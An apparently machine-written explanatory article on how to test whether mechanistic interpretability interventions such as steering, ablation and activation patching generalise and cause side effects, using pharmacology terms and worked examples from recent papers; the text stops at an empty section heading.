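# How to test whether interpretability findings generalise and avoid unintended effects

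## Interventions on model components and the terms taken from pharmacology

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output, using the numbers inside the network as well as the output itself. Much of its evidence comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes one component of a running language model, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and compares the model's behaviour with and without the change. A component can be a single neuron, a larger block of the network, or a direction in the space of the model's internal states.

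Suppose the change makes the model's answers more formal. The researcher may conclude that the component has something to do with formality. But the effect may not appear with other prompts or in other models, and the change may also have altered behaviour that nobody measured. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that an intervention which steers one model on one task may fail on another model or in another setting. Pharmacologists have long asked similar questions about drugs, and interpretability researchers have adopted much of their vocabulary.

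### What there is to intervene on

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps, for each token, a long list of numbers that its layers update one after another. This list is the residual stream. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at a single token. Both parts take the stream as input and add their output to it, so the stream is a running total. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write its value after layer $\ell$ as

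$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ encodes the token itself and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of attention and MLP in layer $k$. An intervention on the stream adds one more term to this sum, and every later layer then works on the altered total.

The obvious components of a model are its neurons, attention heads and layers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) argues that none of these divides a network well. Single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and a whole layer is too coarse. Researchers therefore often look for features, which are directions in the model's activations that each represent one property of the input or output. If $v$ is a unit vector in a feature's direction, the dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how strongly the property is present in the state $h$, and adding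 a multiple of $v$ should strengthen it. Treating features as directions is an approximation, since researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures.

Models seem to represent far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. At most $d$ directions can be orthogonal to one another in a space of $d$ dimensions, so if a model has more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Pushing activations along one direction then also pushes them a smaller amount along others. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things fit it well, but they can arise without it.

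Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for pulling overlapping features apart. A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $z$, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ as a sum of the corresponding directions. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

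### A direction for formality

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, used a published sparse autoencoder to find a direction for informal language in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open-weight model from Google. The autoencoder has 131,072 features for a residual stream of 3,584 numbers. They collected English, Hebrew and Russian sentences in which the same word occurs both literally and as slang, such as "fire" for a blaze and "fire" for something excellent. For each language, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on slang uses than on literal ones. At layer 20, ten features were in the top hundred for all three languages. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the overlap never exceeded seven. They averaged the directions of these ten features and scaled the result to length one.

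The directions of these ten features partly overlap. The average cosine between them was 0.152 (0 means at right angles, 1 means identical), while the cosine between one of the ten and a random feature was about 0.02 in absolute value. Pushing 100 units along one of the ten therefore also pushes about 15 units along another, and about 2 units, in either direction, along a typical unrelated feature.

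Adding the averaged direction makes the model's text more casual, and subtracting it makes the text more formal. Kialy and colleagues had the model complete 20 sentence openings, such as "I think that...", in nine languages, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. In the six languages not used to find the direction, the mean score was 0.548 with the direction subtracted at strength 150 and 0.245 with it added at strength 100. Most of the change was toward informality. Random features produced no comparable shift. The scores are somewhat rough, since their correlation with human ratings was only 0.62.

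### Steering, ablation and activation patching

Most experiments of this kind use one of three interventions. Here $v$ is the informal direction and $h$ is the residual stream at one token. Each intervention replaces $h$ with a new state $h'$.

Steering adds the direction at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Ablation removes whatever the direction was contributing and puts a reference value $r$ in its place, usually zero or the average over many prompts:

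$$h' = h + (r - v \cdot h)\, v$$

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a second run of the model on a different input, whose state is $h^*$:

$$h' = h + (v \cdot h^* - v \cdot h)\, v$$

Suppose $v \cdot h$ is 40 on a slangy prompt and −10 on a formal one. Steering at $\alpha = -50$ moves the slangy prompt from 40 to −10 and the formal prompt from −10 to −60. Ablation with $r = 0$ sets both to zero, which makes the formal prompt less formal. Patching from the formal prompt into the slangy one also moves 40 to −10, but the formal prompt determines the size of that change, whereas in steering the researcher chooses it through $\alpha$. Ablation and patching as written have no adjustable strength, but a researcher can add one by making only part of the replacement.

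Patching works on whole states as well as on single directions. *What's in a Name?*, a 2026 paper on how language models interpret drug names, copied the residual stream at the last token of a real drug's name into a run on an invented name. It then repeated the patch, copying instead from an invented name with a real pharmaceutical affix. For one class of drugs, the second patch had nearly the same effect as the first across the early and middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so most of the model's interpretation of the name came from the affix.

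### Does the effect hold elsewhere, and did anything else change?

A researcher can test whether the formality effect generalises by measuring formality with different prompts, languages or models, but finding side effects requires measuring something other than formality. Kialy and colleagues did some of both. They found that the shift generalised to six new languages. They also found a side effect, which was that about 10% of the steered completions were in a different language from the prompt, usually English.

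*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) scores generalisation and unintended effects separately. "Held-out reuse" measures whether an intervention works on prompts that were not used to choose it, and "off-target preservation" measures how far it shifts the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts. In one experiment, Zhang steered GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, from negative towards positive sentiment. A fixed intervention closed 94% of the gap on held-out prompts on average, though results varied widely between runs. On 32 unrelated exam questions, the same kind of intervention shifted the probabilities by five to twelve times the tolerance Zhang had set. In another model, Qwen3-1.7B, one version of an intervention on refusal came close to the tolerance on unrelated prompts but missed its intended target in all eight runs. A good score on unrelated prompts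 therefore means little without the size of the intended effect.

Zhang also defines a "control certificate" for interventions that come close enough to their target, have little enough effect on a list of other prompts, and stay under a limit on overall size. The certificate covers only the listed prompts, so Zhang tests reuse separately. *STR*, a 2026 paper on reducing the side effects of steering, also calls for evaluating the intended effect separately from everything the intervention should leave unchanged.

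### The terms, for a drug and for a component

In the Merck Manual article *Dose-Response Relationships*, Farinde (2025) describes a drug by plotting the response against the dose. Potency is the position of the curve along the dose axis, and maximal efficacy is the greatest response the drug can produce. In *Drug–Receptor Interactions*, Farinde (2025) defines selectivity as the degree to which a drug acts on one site relative to others, and adds that few if any drugs act on only one kind of receptor.

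| Term | For a drug | For a model component |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | The amount a patient takes | The strength of the intervention, such as $\alpha$ |
| Response | The measured effect, such as a fall in blood pressure | The measured behaviour, such as a formality score |
| Potency | How small a dose is enough | How small a strength is enough; usually the EC50, the dose that produces half the maximum effect |
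| Efficacy | The largest response at any dose | The largest change in the behaviour at any strength |
| Selectivity | How far the drug acts on one site relative to others | How far the intervention changes the target behaviour and not the control behaviours, which it should leave alone |
| Side effect | Any effect other than the intended one | A change in any other behaviour, such as a switch into English |
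| Usable range | Doses high enough to work and too low to poison | Strengths high enough to change the behaviour and too low to break the text |

Potency and efficacy are easy to confuse. Suppose direction A has half its full effect at strength 10 but never lowers the formality score by more than 0.1, while direction B needs strength 60 for half its effect and can lower the score by 0.3. A is more potent and B has the greater efficacy. A researcher who tries only strength 10 may well prefer A, and one who tries only strength 100 will prefer B. (A later section fits the curve that runs through such points.)

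A dose also needs a unit, because the same multiplier can produce pushes of different sizes. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a tool-using agent with a vector for autonomy of length 10.58 and a vector for deference of length 28.54. A multiplier of 3 therefore meant a push of about 32 units for autonomy and 86 for deference. To make doses comparable, some researchers first scale the direction to length one. Others state the push relative to the size of the residual stream, much as a doctor might prescribe by body weight. *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, a 2026 study of whether models report injected pain states, uses a working dose of about 0.6 times the stream's average length. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, set dose 1 at the strongest push under which a model still writes coherent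 text, so the size of that push can differ from model to model.

The effect of a steering vector also depends on which tokens it is applied to. Yap found that the autonomy vector, at multiplier 2, raised the number of tool calls the model made on its own initiative by about one standard deviation when applied to every token, but had no detectable effect when applied only to the tokens the model was generating.

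The usable range of steering strengths can be narrow, as it was for the deference vector in Yap's experiments. When the vector was applied only to the prompt, a multiplier of 1 raised the same count by 0.23 standard deviations and a multiplier of 2 raised it by 0.80. At 3, the model made no tool call in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 38% without steering, which Yap takes as a sign of breakdown. Kialy and colleagues found the upper limit for the formality direction using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. Perplexity stayed low up to strength 100 and rose steeply above it.

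### Where the vocabulary appears

These borrowings do not seem to come from a single founding text, but they were common in papers from 2026. Yap writes of a "therapeutic window". Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compares the EC50 of a steering direction in ordinary chat with its EC50 inside an agent program, and calls the difference a potency shift. *Genesis Steering*, a 2026 paper on choosing data for steering vectors, raises the dose in small steps to find the lowest one that flips the model's response to each prompt. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, a methodological comparison from 2026, marks a flip point, a sweet spot and a collapse point on its dose–response curves. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a 2026 paper on what models can report about their own computation, also borrows from clinical trials. Its "dose ladder"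 is a series of increasing strengths, and its "sham runs" contain no intervention.

These terms do not always keep their pharmacological meaning. Pinto uses "coherent efficacy" for whether the output still makes sense at a given dose, which a pharmacologist would probably treat as a question of toxicity. Many researchers write "specificity" where Farinde would write "selectivity". Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, call the steered behaviour the "source" and every behaviour they measure a "target", so in their terms a side effect is an effect on a target. Zhang instead uses "target" for the behaviour that the intervention is supposed to change.

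## What an experiment on a component can show

A steering or ablation experiment produces a number, such as the average change in a formality score over 20 sentence openings. Researchers usually want to draw a broader conclusion from it, for instance that the model represents formality along a certain direction. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many findings fail to generalise because the conclusions go further than the evidence supports. They think causal inference, the part of statistics concerned with cause and effect, already has the terms needed to match conclusions to evidence.

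One proposal is that every claim should come with an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if it could be computed without error. The intervention class is the set of changes a researcher would have to make to the model to estimate that quantity. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. The evidence identifies an answer only when every explanation in that set implies it.

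For the formality direction from the previous section, the estimand is the average change in the formality score when a researcher adds the direction at layer 20 at a given strength. The intervention class consists of additions of that one vector. Several explanations predict the same fall in the score. The model may use this direction to set its register, or the direction may be a blend of slang, youthfulness and internet talk that happens to lower the score. Steering at more strengths would not separate these explanations, but checking whether the text also sounds younger might. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

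### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, often called the causal ladder. Evidence from one level is not enough to answer questions on the next. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with a model's refusal of harmful requests.

At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, records whether the model refused each one ($y$), and tests whether the activations $h$ at some layer predict refusal, i.e. whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. If they do, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not compute refusal or even contribute to it. For example, an earlier layer might detect violent words, and those words might affect both the later layer's activations and the decision to refuse.

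To remove that doubt, the researcher intervenes by setting the activations to a chosen value $\tilde h$, then compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with the ordinary refusal rate $p(y)$. The $do$ means that the researcher set the value rather than observed it. If the rates differ, changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. The result does not show that the model has no other refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal).

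A counterfactual question concerns a single case. If a jailbreak succeeded on one prompt, for example, a researcher might ask what change in the activations would have made the model refuse it. The answer holds only for that run, and extending it to other prompts requires a further model of how the mechanism works. Such questions are hard in medicine because a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. A researcher can run the same prompt through a language model twice, but must still decide what to hold fixed while the rest of the network reacts to the change. According to Joshi and colleagues, it is an open problem to determine when activation patching answers a counterfactual question at all.

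In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half were worded so that a reader could take them as stronger than the method supported. The study inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure is better evidence of how claims are worded than of how often results are wrong.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Two common claims about a component are that the model needs it for a behaviour and that it is enough to produce the behaviour. Barez and colleagues define a score for each claim. Let $M$ be the model's average score on prompts that call for the behaviour. A component is "replaced" when its real activations are swapped for reference activations, such as averages.

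$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[M(\text{component replaced})]}{\mathbb{E}[M(\text{intact model})]}$$

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[M(\text{everything else replaced})]}{\mathbb{E}[M(\text{intact model})]}$$

Suppose a model scores 0.90 on a task. Ablating a component lowers the score to 0.30, so the component's necessity is 1 − 0.30/0.90 = 0.67. Keeping only that component and ablating everything else gives a score of 0.72, so its sufficiency is 0.72/0.90 = 0.80. Ablating randomly chosen components of the same total size gives a score of 0.80, which is a necessity of 0.11. Ablating the component therefore lowers the score about six times as much as random ablation of the same size.

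Both formulas treat a score of zero as total failure, which is wrong for many tests. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that only guesses scores 0.25. The highest necessity one would expect is then 0.72, so 0.67 would be close to the maximum. A useless component would have a sufficiency of 0.28. This is one reason sufficiency needs a random control too, and Barez and colleagues recommend one for both scores.

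A component can score 0 on necessity and 1 on sufficiency, or the reverse. If two attention heads can each supply the right answer, ablating either one doesn't change the answer, so each has a necessity of 0. Either one alone is enough, so each has a sufficiency of 1. If the two heads instead work in sequence, with the second using the first's output, each has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. Real networks mix both arrangements. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit (a group of components that together carry out a task) is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

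An average can also hide differences between prompts. A necessity of 0.67 may mean that the model loses some accuracy on every kind of prompt, or that it fails on two thirds of them and answers the rest as before. Joshi and colleagues use "necessary" only for the counterfactual claim about a given input. On their reading, a patching experiment that changes the behaviour identifies one sufficient way to control it, but other components may work equally well.

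### Controls made of random components and random networks

The matched random control in the example shows whether the component matters more than others of its size. One random set is not enough, because a set that happens to include an important head will do a lot of damage. A useful control compares the component's score with the spread of scores over many random sets. For steering, the equivalent is a random direction of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens.

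A second kind of control randomises the whole network, to test whether the method finds structure where training has put none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing so many. The paper reproduces the effect in BERT, an early Google language model, with its weights set at random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some internal measurements correlated with whether the review was positive. A standard correction for multiple tests removes that result. Effects that are well above chance, but no larger than those in a randomised network, are harder to catch.

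*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case in sparse autoencoders. The researchers took models from the Pythia family, replaced the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance, and trained autoencoders on the activations. A larger model then described what each of 100 sampled features responded to, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted which tokens activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. When the researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of its usual token representations, the scores fell almost to chance.

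The features themselves did differ. Those from randomised models mostly responded to one or a handful of tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. So the descriptions were often accurate, but an accurate description does not show that the model learned anything. This experiment tested descriptions rather than interventions, but causal methods have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which circuit discovery also returned explanations for random networks.

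If two explanations both outperform a random control, the control cannot show which is correct. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour in one network, that a single circuit could have several interpretations, and that one algorithm could match different parts of the same network. Each of these explanations might pass a test against random components. To tell them apart, a researcher needs an intervention for which they predict different results.

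### What an ablation puts in place of the component

Removing a component from a network means replacing its output with another value, and the choice of value can change the result. Suppose a head outputs 11 along some direction when a name is repeated in the prompt and 9 when it is not. Replacing that output with the average, 10, removes the information about repetition and little else. Replacing it with 0 also removes a constant that later layers have always received. If performance then collapses, the cause may be the missing constant rather than the lost information about repetition.

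*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the same point about zero, an arbitrary value that the model may never produce. Besides zero and mean ablation, researchers use resample ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on another input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses a constant chosen to reduce the model's performance as little as possible. These choices affect what researchers find. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a circuit needed more components to keep performing well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

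The best-studied example is a circuit in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues described in 2023. Its task is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to", where the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) measured how much of the model's performance this circuit preserves. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and the mean-ablation scores rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. Some versions of the test can score a circuit above 100% or below 0%. Because the scores varied for the same circuit, a sufficiency score means little unless the researcher also reports the replacement value.

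It helps to test whether a circuit is both sufficient and necessary for a task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) mean-ablates everything outside each circuit to check that the model can still do the task, then ablates the circuit to check that this destroys performance. If the model passed the first test only because of the particular replacement values, the second test would probably reveal it.

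### The subspace-patching illusion

Patching a single direction can change the output through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number $x$, stores it in three hidden units as $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

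Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

Take an input of 1 and patch in values from an input of 5. Patching the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching the first two units together changes nothing, since $h$ becomes $(5, 0, 1)$ and the output is still 1. Now patch only along the diagonal between those two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The patching formula from the previous section gives

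$$h' = (1, 0, 1) + \left(\tfrac{5}{\sqrt 2} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\right) v = (3, 2, 1)$$

and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The diagonal seems to carry the signal perfectly. In fact the variation in the first unit has pushed the second to a value it never takes on real inputs.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. The model tracks which name came first, and earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as desired. Patching along the direction it found in that MLP removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, while patching the entire MLP increased that preference by 8%.

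They then split the direction into two parts, one of which lay in dimensions that the MLP's output weights ignore, as the toy network ignores its first unit. Removing that part reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction they trained in the residual stream passed the same test, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. An MLP in this model has 3,072 hidden units and writes to a stream of 768 numbers, so its output weights ignore at least 2,304 dimensions in which this kind of accident can occur.

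Researchers dispute what such a result means. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the toy network depend partly on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the axes can make the diagonal look like the genuine signal. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that other researchers reject the idea of a dormant pathway, and offer a test that does not depend on it. They prove that when a researcher splits a state into parts at right angles, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if the remaining parts push the output the opposite way. In the toy network, patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ raises the output by 4 and patching along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ lowers it by 4, so patching both units does nothing.

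Training a direction for the largest possible effect tends to find parts of this kind. Tanyel and Ayvaz give the example of Qwen2.5-0.5B judging a film review. Intervening on the trained direction in the last state before the output moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the whole state. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole state instead of maximising its own effect. They recommend reporting the whole-state patch, which needs no training, beside any learned direction. A learned direction with a larger effect than the patch has not necessarily isolated the concept more cleanly.

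### Components whose effect depends on other components

A patching experiment changes one component while the others carry on as before, so the result depends partly on what the others are doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, separate the two influences by patching in both directions. They use a clean prompt, such as the one with Mary and John, and a corrupted prompt in which no name is repeated. Noising puts a head's corrupted activation into the clean run and measures what the model loses. Denoising puts its clean activation into the corrupted run and measures what the model gains. The two need not match, and the difference is the interaction:

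$$\text{loss from noising} = \text{gain from denoising} + \text{interaction}$$

Denoising one head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small raised the model's preference for the correct name by 2.575, the largest gain of any head. Noising the same head lowered the preference by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. The interaction was −2.281. Corrupting this head does little damage when the rest of the model is working normally, so a researcher who relied on noising would underrate it.

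Relying on denoising causes the opposite error, missing heads that noising finds. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice and pass this information to later heads. Restoring one of them in a run with no repeated name has almost no effect, although noising ranks all nine such heads among the top 26. Over all heads, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.509 on this task in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. It was 0.996 on a test of subject–verb agreement in which the clean and corrupted prompts differed by a single word.

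Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a bound that explains the pattern. The interaction is at most the product of the change in the component, the change in everything that bypasses it, and a measure of how far the later layers depart from linearity. Closely matched prompts therefore keep interactions small, but they can also cause an experiment to miss a mechanism. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, none of the four induction heads, which help to detect the repetition, ranked in the top 26 under noising.

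Groups of heads can also interact. Ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the preference for the correct name by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit push towards the wrong name when the circuit is gone, although they help when it is intact. A necessity score for the circuit therefore includes harm done by heads that the researcher did not ablate. (Some heads also take over when others fail, which a later section covers under self-repair.)

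The obvious remedy is to test components together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 144 heads, there are 10,296 pairs, plus all the larger groups. One compromise is to choose a set first and test it as a unit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) removes and restores the same set of heads jointly, so interactions within the set count towards its score. Another is to test some pairs and predict the effects of the rest. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, tried this in an artificial network of known structure. Raising the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56 cut the average error on untested interventions from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The method found components that could substitute for each other, but it did not reliably find those that worked only in combination.

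### Whether a method that works needs an explanation

A steering vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests is useful even if nobody knows what it represents. In 2025, Nanda and colleagues defended this kind of pragmatic approach, proposing that researchers choose measurable tasks where success would bring a real goal closer, and judge methods by their results on those tasks rather than by how well they seem to explain the model.

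Joshi and colleagues accept that such methods have worked, but object that success on the chosen task may not last outside it. They cite edits to a model's factual knowledge that revert when someone rephrases the question, steering vectors that lose their calibration on unfamiliar inputs, and classifiers on internal activations that fail when the data change. Success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the test but fail at the real goal. They argue that the pragmatist has therefore implicitly assumed some identification.

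The argument is sound, but it does not yet show that causal theory predicts failures better than ordinary testing. Researchers found the failures on the list by trying new inputs, which a careful pragmatist would also do. Joshi and colleagues say their framework should indicate in advance which changes in the data will cause problems, but they leave testing this to future work.

They also accept that some uses require a concept to be identified more precisely than others. Someone steering a model may need to know only the group of dimensions that contains a concept, while someone editing a single piece of knowledge needs to isolate that one element. A direction that mixes slang with youthfulness could therefore be good enough for making text casual, provided the tests cover the settings in which people will use it, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that the model has a variable for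 formality.

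## Whether an effect holds across inputs, contexts and models

An effect that appears on one set of prompts can fail elsewhere for several reasons, and each needs its own test. Suppose a researcher has shown that the formality direction changes the formality of 20 sentence openings. The table lists what could change next.

| What changes | Example for the formality direction |
|---|---|
| The prompt | New sentence openings of the same kind |
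| The wording | "I think that..." becomes "In my view..." |
| The format | A dialogue or an exam question replaces the sentence opening |
| The surrounding instructions | A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) asks for formal text |
| The training run | The same design and data, with different random starting weights |
| The model | A larger Gemma model, or one from another company |

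A finding that holds across different inputs may not hold across contexts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering vectors from different random samples of the same questions. When each sample had at least 200 questions, the vectors were nearly identical (cosine similarity above 0.99). Changing the template around the questions lowered the similarity to as little as 0.07.

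### Averages and reversed effects

Most steering results are averages over many prompts, which can hide opposite effects on different prompts. A vector might move the measured behaviour by +0.5 on 70 of 100 prompts and by −0.5 on the other 30. The mean is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.20, the same as for a vector that moves the behaviour by +0.20 on every prompt. A significance test would not reveal the problem, since the first vector's mean is still more than four standard errors above zero. Neither would a matched random control, whose mean would probably be close to zero. Researchers have to look at individual prompts, or at least report the fraction on which the behaviour moves the wrong way.

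Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report this variation prompt by prompt. They used contrastive activation addition, a common way to compute a steering vector. It starts from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other does not. For example, a question might offer ten dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, to test for a preference for quick rewards. The researcher runs the model on each question twice, once with each answer filled in, and averages the differences:

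$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h(x_i, y_i^+) - h(x_i, y_i^-)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one layer, $x_i$ is a question, $y_i^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_i^-$ is the other answer.

Tan and colleagues measured the effect by leaving the answer blank and comparing logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. The propensity for a behaviour is the logit of $y^+$ minus the logit of $y^-$. They measured propensity at seven multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call steerability. A slope of 0.5 means that raising the multiplier by 1 raises the propensity by 0.5. They call questions with a negative slope "anti-steerable", because raising the multiplier lowers the propensity.

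This test covered 40 sets of questions, each about one behaviour, in Llama-2-7b-Chat from Meta and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat from Alibaba. Steerability varied widely within every set. In several sets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable.

A figure near one half can reflect either chance or a real reversal on some inputs. A vector unrelated to the behaviour will still raise the logits on some questions and lower them on others, so about half of its effects will be negative by chance. But in some sets the slopes formed two separate clusters, one of them below zero, which small random shifts would not produce. Testing random vectors of the same length would show how many reversals to expect by chance. A reversed effect also does not always change the answer. If the logit difference favours $y^+$ by 2, a shift of −0.5 leaves the answer unchanged.

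Part of the variation came from the layout of the answers. Tan and colleagues had balanced their questions so that $y^+$ was equally often option A and option B, and equally often "Yes" and "No" where those were the options. This should have kept the vector from encoding a letter, but some vectors still worked much better when $y^+$ was B, and others when it was A. The bias is in how far steering moves the model, so correcting the model's initial preference for one letter would not remove it. Layout explained a large part of the variation in some sets, while in others most of the variation remained unexplained. Researchers can check for this problem by reporting the effect separately for each layout.

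### Why some behaviours steer more reliably

Braun investigated why some behaviours respond to steering more reliably than others, using the same method at layer 13 of Llama-2-7b-Chat on 36 question sets of the same kind, each with 1,000 questions. For each behaviour, Braun computed a vector from 250 questions and tested it at multiplier 1 on 500 others. Steering lowered the propensity it should have raised on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

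Two properties of the training activations predicted how well a vector would work. One is directional agreement, which is how closely the 250 individual differences point in the same direction as their average. Suppose two differences each have length 10. If they point the same way, their average also has length 10. If they are at right angles, it has length 7.1, and if they are opposite, they cancel. Disagreement therefore shortens the average. If every difference $\Delta_i$ has the same length $r$, the mean cosine between the differences and the vector is

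$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Delta_i \cdot v}{r\,\|v\|} = \frac{\|v\|}{r}$$

For the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences were about twice as long as the vector, which corresponds to a mean cosine of roughly 0.5. For the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, so the mean cosine was below about 0.25. (The lengths do vary within each set, so these cosines are approximate.)

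The other property is how well the vector separates the two kinds of answer. Braun projected the training activations onto the line through their two averages, and calculated

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the two groups and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, $d'$ is 1 and they overlap a great deal. Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement and higher $d'$ both went with larger effects and fewer reversals.

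Both measures use only the activations from which the vector is computed, so a researcher can check them before steering. However, they describe a behaviour as a whole and do not identify the questions on which steering will backfire.

Braun also trained two standard linear classifiers to tell the two kinds of answer apart. Both separated them almost completely, even for behaviours that steer badly. This is weak evidence that the model represents these behaviours clearly along some direction that averaging misses, because Braun had only 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions. With fewer points than dimensions, a linear classifier can nearly always separate two groups, even if the labels are random. Separation on activations that the classifier had not seen would be better evidence.

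Braun tested whether the training prompt affects how well steering vectors work, using seven templates that differed in whether the answer was filled in, whether an instruction encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and whether five worked examples came first. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. All seven templates raised the propensity for the behaviour on average, but none was clearly best, and each produced reversals on 29% to 43% of the questions. Behaviours that steered well with one template usually steered well with the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of templates. On individual questions the correlations were much more mixed, and some were negative, so two vectors can look equally reliable on average but fail on different questions.

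Braun concludes that the unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour and that better training data cannot fix it. The results fit this explanation but do not establish it. All seven templates used the same questions and averaging method. The test questions all had the same format, which may have favoured vectors trained on it. The link between geometry and steerability is also a correlation, and Braun suggests that both may depend on whether the model has a single coherent direction for the behaviour.

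These results all come from one model answering multiple-choice questions. In a shorter paper on the same experiments, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues expect the results to extend to other methods that add a constant vector, but they are unsure about methods that transform the state in more complicated ways.

### Changed instructions around the prompt

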